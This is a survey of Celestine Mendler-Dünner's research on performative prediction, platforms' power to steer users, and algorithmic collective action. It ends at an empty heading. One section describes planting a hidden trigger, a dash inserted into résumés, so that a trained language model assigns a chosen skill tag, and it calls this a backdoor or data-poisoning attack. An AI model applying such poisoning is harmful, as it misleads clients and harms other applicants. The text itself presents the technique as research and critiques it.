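# Celestine Mendler-Dünner on performative prediction and the societal effects of algorithms

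## From fast training software to a theory of performative prediction, up to 2022

Celestine Mendler-Dünner (born 1990) is a computer scientist who studies machine learning in its social setting. Her main subject is performativity, the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. For example, a traffic app that forecasts a clear road sends drivers onto it, and a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In 2020 she co-wrote the paper that brought this effect into the mathematics of machine learning and founded the field of performative prediction. Since then she has worked on measuring how much digital platforms influence their users and on how users can influence the platforms' algorithms.

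She earned her doctorate at ETH Zurich in collaboration with IBM Research. She then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, and two as a group leader at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute launched in 2023, recruited her as one of its first principal investigators, and her group there was called Algorithms and Society. In September 2026 she left for ETH Zurich. The ETH Board's *18 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2025) lists her post as Associate Professor of Artificial Intelligence. She remains a fellow of the ELLIS Institute for a year.

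### Early work on training speed

Her work with IBM, published under the name Celestine Dünner, aimed to train machine-learning models faster. *Snap ML* (Dünner, Parnell and colleagues, 2018) describes software for training generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, on data too large for one machine. Much of the time in such training is spent moving data and synchronising processors. To reduce this time, Snap ML splits the work across machines, then across the graphics processors (GPUs) in each machine, then across the cores of each GPU. GPUs in the same machine exchange updates often over fast links, while the machines synchronise less often over the slower network. Each GPU loads the next batch of data while it computes on the current one. On a public log of 4.2 billion advertising records, Snap ML used 16 GPUs to train a logistic regression roughly ten times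 faster than any earlier published result at the same accuracy, including those from Google's TensorFlow.

Two smaller papers followed. In *Differentially Private Stochastic Coordinate Descent*, Damaskinos, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) added noise to a training method of this kind so that the result reveals little about any individual. Their version matched the usual private method with much less tuning. *Test-time Collective Prediction* (2021) combined the predictions of separate models using a method based on a 1974 account of how a group reaches consensus, in which each member repeatedly averages the others' beliefs, weighted by how much it trusts them.

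### An old doubt about forecasting

Economists worried about performativity long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone. Unlike a weather forecast, an economic forecast with authority and reach changes the outcome by changing what people do. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the field back to this argument.

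Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a formal reply in 1954 for prices, and Herbert Simon gave one the same year for elections in which a published poll draws voters toward the leader or the underdog. Let the outcome be a number between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ. The forecast comes true, even after everyone has read it, if R(ŷ) = ŷ. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if R has no jumps, its graph must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

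The argument shows that such a forecast exists, but not how to find it. It also concerns a single public number about a whole economy or electorate. A modern predictive model instead makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features, and it may be too simple to be exactly right even if its predictions stayed secret.

### The 2020 framework

Machine learning theory had passed this debate by. Its standard setting assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, whatever model anyone fits to them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave up that assumption and kept the rest; Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt were the other two authors. In their framework a model has parameters θ, a list of numbers, and deploying it yields data with a distribution D(θ). The function D is the distribution map. Write Risk(θ, P) for the expected loss of model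 θ on data from a distribution P. What the deployer actually incurs is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

This is the model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. The parameters affect both the loss and, through D, the data. The effect on the data is difficult to handle because nobody knows D in advance. As a simplification, D has no memory, so deploying the same model next year must give the same data as deploying it today.

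A model is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. Anyone can check stability by collecting current data, refitting the model and comparing the two versions. Optimality is much harder to certify, because data gathered under one model do not generally show what people would do under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, since the deployer sees no data that contradict the model, though a better one may exist.

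To prove anything, the framework needs a limit on how strongly people react. The map D has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. With ε = 0 nobody reacts and ordinary supervised learning returns.

Because θ enters the performative risk twice, there are two ways to lower it. Suppose φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the replacement's risk like this:

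PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term before the bracket measures learning, or fitting current data better. The bracket measures steering, or moving people toward data that are easier to predict. They admit that the equation is algebraically a tautology, but it shows that a firm can improve its accuracy without understanding anyone better, provided it can move enough people. Mendler-Dünner's later notion of performative power measures a firm's ability to move people.

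### When retraining settles down

In practice companies meet performativity as drift. The model gets worse, they refit it on fresh data, and after a while they refit it again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this chase comes to an end. Their theorem needs a loss that is γ-strongly convex in the parameters (it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ) and β-smooth in the data (moving a data point by one unit changes the loss's gradient by at most β). If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable point θₛ, and after k rounds of retraining from any start θ₀,

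‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

Each round thus leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the distance to the stable point.

The proof compares two starting models, θ and φ, and writes G(θ) for the model that best fits the data θ produces. At G(φ), the gradient of the loss on φ's data is zero. The data from θ are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ away from those data, so by smoothness the gradient of the loss on θ's data at G(φ) is at most βε‖θ − φ‖. By strong convexity, it is also at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to G(θ), the minimum on θ's data. Retraining therefore leaves the two models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If this factor is less than 1, retraining has a single fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it.

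Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In their counterexample for strong convexity, the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and people respond so that y = εθ. The loss is convex but not strongly convex, and from any start except 0 retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Convergence here therefore depends on strong convexity, which mainly speeds up ordinary learning.

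Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast θ between 0 and 1 makes an event happen with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ, and that the loss is squared error. The best fit to current data is the current frequency of the event. If the first forecast is 0.2, the event happens 40% of the time, so retraining gives 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55, converging to 0.6, where forecast and frequency agree. The gap to 0.6 halves every round, which is the slowest rate the theorem allows, since ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2. The expected error at the stable point is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

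If the forecast is 1 instead, the probability rises to 0.8 and the expected error falls to 0.20, the lowest any forecast achieves. Measured from the stable point, the learning term is 0.40, much worse than before, because a forecast of 1 is wrong four times in ten on the old data. The steering term is −0.20, so all of the gain comes from moving the outcome. But the forecast is no longer calibrated, because it treats as certain something that happens 80% of the time.

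Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. In the illustration L is 1, so the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4. The bound is reassuring only when people react weakly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found in simulations that stable models did markedly worse than optimal ones, even where retraining provably converges. In other cases there is no gap. In a travel-time example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020), a forecast of a slow trip keeps drivers away and so shortens the trip. Suppose the route takes 30 minutes, rain adds 10, and each minute forecast above 30 shortens the trip by a quarter of a minute. The stable forecast for a rainy day is then 38 minutes, and the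 trip takes exactly 38 minutes, which leaves no error for steering to reduce.

The 2020 paper tested retraining on a simulated bank, using real records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. The bank predicts default with a logistic regression on ten features. Applicants can alter three of them (use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans). To look safer, each applicant shifts these three by ε times the model's weights, which doesn't change their chance of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε.

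That broadly agrees with the theorem, but the test is loose. Only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition for full retraining. No setting met the tighter condition for the variant that takes one gradient step per round, yet this variant still converged when ε was small. The conditions therefore look stricter than necessary in this case. Because the applicants' behaviour came from a formula, the experiment shows how retraining behaves if people respond that way but provides no evidence that they do.

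### Deploying, exploring and modelling the response

The retraining theorem assumes that the bank sees the entire new distribution after each deployment. Real data arrive one record at a time, so the bank must also decide when to release the updated model, a question that doesn't arise in ordinary training. In their follow-up, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared greedy deployment, which releases the model after every record, with lazy deployment, which collects many records between releases. Both reach the stable point when ε is below γ/β. Ignoring constants, the greedy method needs around 100 records and 100 releases to reduce the expected squared distance from the stable point to 0.01. A lazy method whose waiting time grows with the square of the round number needs around 1,000 records but only 10 releases. Lazy deployment therefore suits a firm with plenty of data and costly releases.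 It also works better when people react strongly to the model, because the greedy method's pull toward the stable point depends on γ − εβ, which shrinks as ε approaches γ/β. The credit simulations were consistent with this, with greedy deployment preferable at ε = 0.001 and lazy deployment clearly better at ε = 100, though the latter is far outside the range that the theory covers.

Both methods aim at stability. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, went after the optimum, and counted the cost of searching for it. Their measure, performative regret, adds up over all deployments how much each model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. But a firm that deploys a model sees a whole sample of data,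 on which it can score every other model as well, and the sensitivity limits how wrong those scores can be. Return to the illustration and suppose the forecaster has only ever published 0.6, at an error of 0.24, and knows that ε is at most 0.5. On the data from that deployment a forecast of 0 has error 0.60. People's reaction could lower this by at most 0.30, so 0 cannot beat 0.6, and the forecaster can rule it out untried. A forecast of 1 has error 0.40 and could come down to 0.20, so it stays in the running. With this device the regret after T deployments grows roughly as

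√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

where d describes how large the region of nearly optimal models is. If people barely react, only √T remains. A standard bandit method would go on paying for every irregularity of the loss function, and the method of Jagadeesan and colleagues does not even need the loss to be convex.

Exploration by deployment still means experimenting on people. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) instead estimates the causal effect of predictions from data. Another alternative is to deduce people's reactions from a model of individual behaviour. This is the approach of strategic classification, the study of people who alter their features to win a favourable decision. The usual model assumes that everyone knows the decision rule and responds perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner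 and Hardt (2021) argued that this is a poor foundation. Perfect responders move exactly to the threshold or not at all, which should leave a spike in the data at the cutoff and a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show neither around 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, and Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump where the site rounds to the next half star. A field experiment in Kenya is stronger evidence than the credit scores, where differences between lenders' cutoffs might blur a spike. Participants who saw the exact rule of a mock credit app changed their behaviour in the right direction on the whole, but their responses varied widely.

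The perfect-response model is fragile in theory too. If any fraction of people, however small, never react, the stable point disappears. Strategic applicants leave a gap just below the threshold, so the bank can lower the threshold within that gap without admitting any more of them, and correct its errors on people who don't react. Retraining then moves the threshold back and forth without end. A bank that computes its optimal rule from the perfect-response model also sets the strictest threshold in a broad class of plausible models. It therefore imposes the highest social burden, which is the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead proposed noisy response, in which each person reacts to a slightly misperceived version of the rule. The noise smooths out the jumps, restores stable points and leads to milder thresholds. A bank could also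 estimate the noise and the costs of changing features by studying individuals before it deploys a rule.

### Whether a stable or accurate forecast is a good one

Social burden points to a more general objection, that a forecast can be stable, and even accurate, and still be bad for the people it concerns. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), by Juan Carlos Perdomo, first author of the 2020 paper, bears directly on this objection. Its first result is encouraging for forecasters. When predictions influence outcomes but not people's features, an efficient algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and can make them calibrated within many subgroups at once. The result requires no limit on sensitivity, so it covers abrupt responses, such as a school that gives extra help to every pupil whose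 score falls below a line. The method runs an online algorithm that stays calibrated even against an adversary, then draws at random from the prediction rules it used along the way. The error falls as one over the square root of the number of observations. This goes further than the 1954 answer to Morgenstern, which established only that a self-consistent forecast exists. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, these calibrated forecasts are also performatively stable.

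But calibrated forecasts can be nearly worthless. In Perdomo's counterexample, an event's probability is the forecast plus 0.01 when the forecast is at most 0.5, and the forecast minus 0.01 when it is higher. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration. Yet the expected error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible in this setting, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would reduce the error to 0.01.

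This result concerns accuracy, so it proves only half of the objection. The earlier illustration shows the other half if the event is default on a loan. The stable forecast leaves 60% of borrowers in default. The most accurate forecast announces certain default and raises the rate to 80%, while a forecast of 0 would hold it to 30% but has the largest error, 0.30. The more accurate the forecast, the worse the outcome for borrowers. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that the loss function need not measure accuracy alone and can also encode which outcomes are desirable. If the loss is the default rate itself, a forecast of 0 becomes performatively optimal. The mathematics works equally well with either loss, and whoever deploys the model chooses between them.

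## Measuring how far predictions steer people, 2022 to 2024

The theorems and simulations so far take people's reaction to a prediction as given. From 2022, Mendler-Dünner worked on estimating that reaction. The direct way is to deploy different models and compare the results, but a lender can hardly assign interest rates at random to see who defaults, and an outside investigator can't change a platform's algorithm.

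### Predicting from predictions

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, which she wrote with Frances Ding and Yixin Wang, relies on records that a deployed model leaves behind. Suppose a lender has kept each past borrower's features x, predicted risk ŷ and outcome y. The lender trains a second model to predict y from x and ŷ together. If this second model captures how predictions affect outcomes, the lender can feed it the predictions of a planned new model and see what would follow before deploying anything. The quantity to estimate is

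M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

This is the expected outcome for a person with features x if someone set the prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention, which differs from observing people who happened to receive that prediction.

The effect of a prediction is hard to measure because most predictors are deterministic. Everyone with the same features gets the same prediction, so the records never show how such a person would have fared under a different one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outcome is y = x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the prediction, and that the deployed predictor is ŷ = 2x. The records then show y = 2x. They would show the same if the prediction had no effect and the feature's direct effect were twice as large, or if the feature had no direct effect and the outcome simply equaled the prediction. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these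 three cases.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found three conditions, any one of which is enough to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of people's features. One is randomness in the predictions, such as noise a firm might add for privacy. People with the same features then receive different predictions, and the effect can be identified for every prediction they had some chance of receiving. Another is discrete predictions, such as accept or reject. Such predictions jump at a cutoff while people's features vary smoothly across it, so a jump in outcomes there must come from the prediction. Extending that estimate to people far from the cutoff requires assuming that the effects of features and prediction add together.

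The last condition is that the predictor is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes. If the predictor in the example were ŷ = 2x + x², the recorded outcomes would follow y = 2x + 0.5x². Anyone who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can attribute the squared term to the prediction and recover the 0.5. This condition is the most convenient, since modern models are usually complex, but also the hardest to trust, because a curved direct effect could produce the same records.

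They tested the method on US Census income data, using a formula to simulate the effect of predictions. Under each of the three conditions, the second model did as well on a newly deployed predictor as a model trained on that predictor's own data. For the condition that requires noise, a small amount was enough. When none of the conditions held, including ŷ as a feature made the results worse, because the second model put all its weight on ŷ. Since the effects were simulated, the tests show only that the method can recover an effect of the assumed form, in which one person's prediction can't influence another person's outcome. The practical advice doesn't depend on that assumption. Organisations should record their predictions, which few public datasets include, and change their models in small steps.

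### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is a real case of discrete predictions. It labelled students as low, moderate or high risk from 2012 to 2023. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, which Mendler-Dünner did not co-author, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) estimated the labels' effect directly from the jump at the cutoff, without fitting a second model of the kind just described. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

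The system estimates each student's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of about 0.03 either way. It labels a student high risk if the whole range lies below 0.785, low risk if the whole range lies above it, and moderate risk otherwise. Students just on either side of a boundary are nearly alike except for the label. A high-risk label should bring extra help, and if the help works, the warning is less likely to come true.

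Changing the label from moderate to high raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. From low to moderate, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An effect of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile of graduation rates and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The study had records on roughly 215,000 eighth-graders, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk boundary to count in the first estimate. It is also unclear what schools did in response to the labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically recorded what they did.

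The scores ranked students well. About 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk. The ranking was less fair across racial groups. Among students whose true graduation rate was 80%, white students had scores around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the white students first.

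Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Dropout was so concentrated, with five schools accounting for a tenth of the state's total, that school and district information alone would be enough to identify a group just as suitable for help. This assumes that the available help works for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If so, individual predictions would add little, even if the system was accurate and its interventions were effective.

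### Performative power

A school system wants its predictions to change outcomes. For a commercial platform, the ability to change what people do is also a form of power over them, and Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure it. They define a firm's performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of participants, such as a video site's viewers, and F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the ranking rules it could deploy. For a participant u, z(u) is the current data and z_f(u) is the data that would result if the firm took action f. The distance between the two is dist. The formula averages this distance over chance variation (E) and over all participants, then takes the largest average across the actions in F ("sup", the supremum).

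An investigator has to specify each part. To study a video site's power over viewers, z(u) could be the hours a person spends on radical content. To study its power over creators, z(u) could be the length and type of their videos. The investigator does not need to define the market, which is notoriously difficult for platforms. Economists' usual measures depend on prices or market shares, but many platforms charge users nothing, and a person can hold accounts on several at once. If a regulator overlooks a competitor, the measurement still reflects that competitor's influence, because users who can leave are harder to steer.

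Performative power, P, also limits what a firm can gain by steering. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, a firm that only fits its model to current data comes within 4LP of the lowest possible performative risk. This bound is informative only when P is small. In the earlier illustration, a forecaster publishing 0.6 could cut the event's frequency by 0.3, so P is at least 0.3 and the bound on the gain is at least 1.2. That is more than the largest possible error, which is 1, and far more than the actual gain from steering, which is 0.04.

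Hardt and colleagues used strategic classification to study what makes a firm powerful. Let Δγ be how much more a person values acceptance by this firm than the best alternative. People will put at most Δγ worth of effort into changing their features, so a monopolist's power is at most proportional to Δγ, and it is zero if an equally good alternative exists. A single threshold for everyone doesn't use all of this power, because people far above it need no effort and people far below it give up. Full personalisation maximises the firm's power, because the firm can set a separate rule for each person that requires the full Δγ of effort.

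Competition can eliminate this power. Suppose two firms offer interchangeable services, and everyone goes to whichever treats them better. In a symmetric equilibrium, both firms use the lowest threshold at which they don't lose money. Neither can raise it, because its applicants would go to the other. This parallels Bertrand competition, where two sellers of the same good are enough to push the price down to cost. In a related model with many firms that share the participants equally, the market approaches a performatively stable point as the number of firms grows. If the firms collude, they have a monopolist's power and choose the performative optimum.

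These results give reasons to expect power in some markets and not in others, but they don't measure it. The models of monopoly and of two competing firms also assume perfect responses, an assumption the same three researchers had criticised a year earlier. In addition, few large platforms face a perfect substitute.

### The causal effect of position

P is defined as a maximum over the actions open to the firm, so measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on P. Hardt and colleagues chose a simple action, swapping the first two items that a platform shows. The causal effect of position is the average change, across viewers, in how often they choose the item that the swap moves from first to second.

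Three steps together show that P is at least as large as the causal effect of position. First, a platform that ranks by score can swap the top two items for everyone by adjusting the scores slightly, so the swap belongs to F. Second, a person's total change in consumption is at least as large as the change for one item. Third, the average of signed changes, in which increases and decreases can cancel, is never larger than the average of their sizes.

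The argument also depends on the assumption that people do not influence one another. Studies usually change the page for a few users, whereas P measures the effect of changing it for everybody. If viewers copy what their friends watch, the two effects can differ. Where the assumption is plausible, existing studies can be used to measure power. One study of search advertising found that the first slot brings 0.0048 more clicks per display than the second, an increase of 21%.

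### Estimating influence without an experiment

Often there is neither an experiment nor a convenient cutoff. A video site recommends cryptocurrency videos to people who already watch them, so a simple comparison confuses the effect of the recommendations with its cause. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, treated the platform as a controller acting on a system that changes over time. Let xₜ be what a user consumes in week t, along with other relevant measurements, and uₜ what the platform recommends:

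xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(uₜ₋₁) + ξₜ

uₜ = h(xₜ) + r(uₜ₋₁)

The term ξₜ is an outside shock to consumption, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin. The steerability of consumption is how much the expected xₜ changes when uₜ₋₁ moves from one setting to another, and this change depends only on g.

The platform's rule may be completely deterministic, because consumption varies and a responsive platform changes its recommendations accordingly. Suppose two viewers watched the same amount of cryptocurrency video this week, but one had watched far more the week before. Because the site also takes account of its past recommendations, it now recommends different things to them. Any average difference in what such viewers watch next week is the effect of the recommendations.

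Cheng and colleagues proved that shocks in two successive periods are enough for this, and that fewer generally are not. If all the relations are linear, one shock can be enough, provided the auditor observes at least two earlier periods. They advise auditors to use data from just after unexpected events.

The comparison of the two viewers depends on the assumption that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and the recommendations. A habit that this week's data don't capture would violate this assumption. The model also requires the effects of past consumption and recommendations to be additive, the shocks to be independent over time, and the platform to respond to enough aspects of consumption. An auditor who knows enough about the algorithm can check the last requirement.

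The empirical test used American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018 and treated price as the platform's action. With one past period to adjust for, the data contained every combination of price and history that the estimate needed. With nine past periods, combinations were missing for about a quarter of the data at high prices. This supports assuming a short memory to make estimation possible, but it doesn't show that people on a recommendation platform have short memories.

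### The online search experiment

For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt ran an experiment on real users without the platforms' cooperation. Carovano worked at the Italian Competition Authority, but the paper does not represent its views. The three wrote a Chrome extension, Powermeter, that hides a page of search results, rearranges it in a randomly chosen way and then reveals it. This takes about 40 milliseconds, too little for users to notice. The extension never adds content. It stores the arrangement each query received, so that reloading the page does not change it, and it records the position of each click but not the query or the site visited.

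Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks in their everyday searches. The researchers excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might behave differently because they know they are being studied, and from pages that the extension could not read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. The extension either left a page unchanged or altered it in one of six ways: swapping results 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3; hiding the Shopping box, which displays products; hiding the box and the top advertisements; or hiding both and swapping results 1 and 2. The researchers measured the effect of adding a box or advertisements by comparing pages that showed them with pages where the extension hid them.

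| Change to the Google page | Searches covered | Clicks lost by the affected result |
|---|---|---|
| First result moves down one place | All | 44% |
| First result moves down two places | All | More than 50% |
| Second result moves down one place | All | 39% |
| Shopping box appears | Those with a Shopping box | 23% for the first result |
| Box and advertisements appear | Those with a Shopping box | 44% for the first result |
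| Box appears and first result moves down one place | Those with a Shopping box | 53% |
| Box and advertisements appear and first result moves down one place | Those with a Shopping box | 66% |

In absolute terms, moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. The effect on Bing was even larger, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution because it rests on only about 600 queries. They plot confidence bounds but do not give the numbers. A rough calculation, assuming equal groups and independent clicks, gives a margin of about 1.6 points on the 19-point drop. The 66% figure for searches with a Shopping box is much less certain, because these searches made up only 3.2% of the total. That leaves about 200 clicks per arrangement and a margin of about 8 points on a 25-point drop. One person's clicks tend to resemble each other, so the true margins are probably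 wider.

In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks, so all of these orders would be close to performatively stable for a search engine that ranked only by clicks. But users also responded to quality, since Google's own top result drew more clicks in first place than either of its replacements did.

### The Google Shopping case

The experiment's arrangements imitate conduct for which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had demoted rival price-comparison sites in its results, often by several places, and displayed its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. A central technical question in the case was how many clicks such changes divert. The Commission had tried an experiment on Bing but had to stop after a week because the altered results were so much worse for users.

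Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how their figures could enter such a case by estimating how much of a rival site's incoming traffic Google can redirect:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

The first 0.8 is the assumed share of the site's visitors who come from Google, close to a figure of up to 82% in the Commission's decision. The 0.7 is the assumed share of those visitors who arrive while the site is among the top two results. Only the 0.66 comes from the experiment, which measured the loss for the first result. The second 0.8 reduces that loss, on the assumption that the second result loses a fifth less.

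That number is also questionable because it includes the effect of ordinary advertisements, while the case concerned demotion and Google's own boxes. Using the 53% measured for those two changes lowers the result to about 24%, and using the 44% for demotion alone lowers it to about 20%. Both are still substantial shares of a business's visitors, and rivals in the actual case often fell by more than one place.

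The evidence has clear limits as a basis for a legal finding, because a court would want a sample that represents the users in question. The participants were people the researchers trusted and approached personally or by email, and little is known about them beyond their age group and search language. The Commission had, however, found an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places, which is reassuring.

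A harder problem is that the analysis assumes a changed page does not affect how anyone, including the same person, responds to later searches. That is reasonable for occasional swaps that nobody notices. But people click on the first result partly because they have learned that Google puts good results there. If Google permanently demoted good results, users might learn to scroll further or change search engine, and the effect would shrink. Five months of random swaps measure how far users would follow Google at first, which may overstate its power in the long run.

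Even a perfect estimate would not settle whether Google broke the law. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that it is up to the investigator to fill in the definition meaningfully, which requires knowledge of the field, and that its place in existing legal frameworks is an open question. Hardt and colleagues had earlier described performative power as a way to flag markets for closer investigation, since power is not the same as harm. Any useful search engine has the power to redirect clicks, because users follow its ranking. The same 44% loss could result from demoting a rival or from moving a poor result out of first place, and telling these apart requires evidence about the quality of the results and the firm's reasons for its ranking.

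## What users and workers can do in response, 2023 to 2026

Performative power measures what a platform can do to the people who use it. Those people also supply the data and labour that the platform runs on, and some use this to push back. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) collected 30 cases from forums, news reports and research. Uber drivers log out together so that the app registers a shortage and raises fares. Amazon delivery drivers hang phones in trees to get priority for offers based on location. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors call this algorithmic collective action, meaning that a group coordinates changes to its own data or behaviour to influence a platform's algorithm. They study how large such a group must be and when members benefit from joining.

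### Planting a signal

The first mathematical treatment came from Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*; Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic were the other two authors. In their model a fraction α of the population forms a collective, whose members change their data according to an agreed rule. The firm trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

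where P₀ is the distribution of unaltered data and P* the distribution of the members' altered data.

The simplest goal is to plant a signal. Members add a mark to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video or an odd character in a résumé, and attach the label they want, such as "high quality". They succeed if the trained model later gives that label to people who carry the mark. Let ξ be the share of ordinary data that carries the mark already. If the firm's classifier is the best possible for the data it sees, the success rate is at least

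1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξ

This follows because such a classifier picks the most common label for any given set of features. In a population of 100,000, with α = 1% and ξ = 0.1%, 1,000 members carry the mark with the chosen label, and 99 outsiders carry it by chance. At worst, each of the 99 has some other label but the same features as a different member, and so cancels that member's influence. The collective still prevails in 901 of 1,000 cases, or about 90%. If ξ is 1%, there are 990 such outsiders, and the guarantee falls to 1%. A small group therefore needs a rare mark for a strong guarantee, though with a common one it may still do far better than the guarantee. The full theorem subtracts another term if the classifier is not optimal. Hardt and colleagues corrected that term in 2024, which doesn't affect the formula above.

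People often can't change their labels, so in a weaker version of the strategy, only members who already have the desired label add the mark. The guarantee then also depends on how likely that label is for the set of features that least suggests it. If the rest of a résumé points overwhelmingly to another profession, the mark isn't enough to change the prediction.

A collective can also try to erase a signal. Video makers who don't want length to affect their ranking could relabel their data as if the length were unknown. This requires statistics about the whole population, which members can estimate by pooling their data. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a firm minimises a convex loss, a large enough collective can make it adopt a specific model by supplying data whose effect on the parameters cancels that of everyone else's data. The better that model already fits the ordinary data,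 the fewer members this takes.

### The résumé experiments

Hardt and colleagues tested the planted signal on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to tag each résumé with up to ten IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with collectives of different sizes. The signal was a small dash, an unused formatting symbol, inserted every 20 words. They measured success by putting the same dash into the test résumés and counting how often the model assigned the chosen skill.

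When members changed both text and label, the model reliably gave the chosen tag even though they made up well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the tag, or 1% to 5% of all the data, depending on the skill. Even then, the model added the tag to its list but did not consistently rank it first. Randomising some of the labels in the data made the text-only strategy much more effective, as the theory predicts, because the other words in a résumé then become less useful for predicting the right tag. Longer training also helped the collective, because a firm that fits its data more closely is easier to influence.

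This is a backdoor attack, a form of data poisoning in which altered training examples teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger. Hardt and colleagues reply that their approach is not adversarial, since members are using their own data to pursue legitimate interests that differ from the firm's. That is a fair answer about motive, but the strategy can also harm people who have done the collective no wrong. A dash is no evidence that someone can administer a database, yet a client may hire on the strength of the tag and another applicant may lose out because of it. The firm would also have good reason to look for such marks, and the experiments did not include a firm that does. The strategy also works only if the altered data reach the training set, and *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that users may have no control over this. It proposes that they instead use a limited number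 of queries to a deployed system to find changes to their inputs that correct its harmful errors.

Free riding is an older problem. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it, because each can leave the effort to others. Hardt and colleagues adapt the argument. Suppose that joining costs c, and that a member's benefit equals the collective's success S(α), while an outsider gets a fraction γ of it. Joining is then rational only if

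S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

With invented values of c = 0.2 and γ = 0.5, success must exceed 0.4. For a mark with ξ = 0.1%, the bound guarantees that level once 0.17% of the population has joined, and the collective then sustains itself. Until then, a union or someone else must cover the members' costs. But if outsiders get 90% of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. The dash seems vulnerable to such free-riding, since a freelancer who hears about it could use it on an application without having contributed training data.

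### Promoting a song

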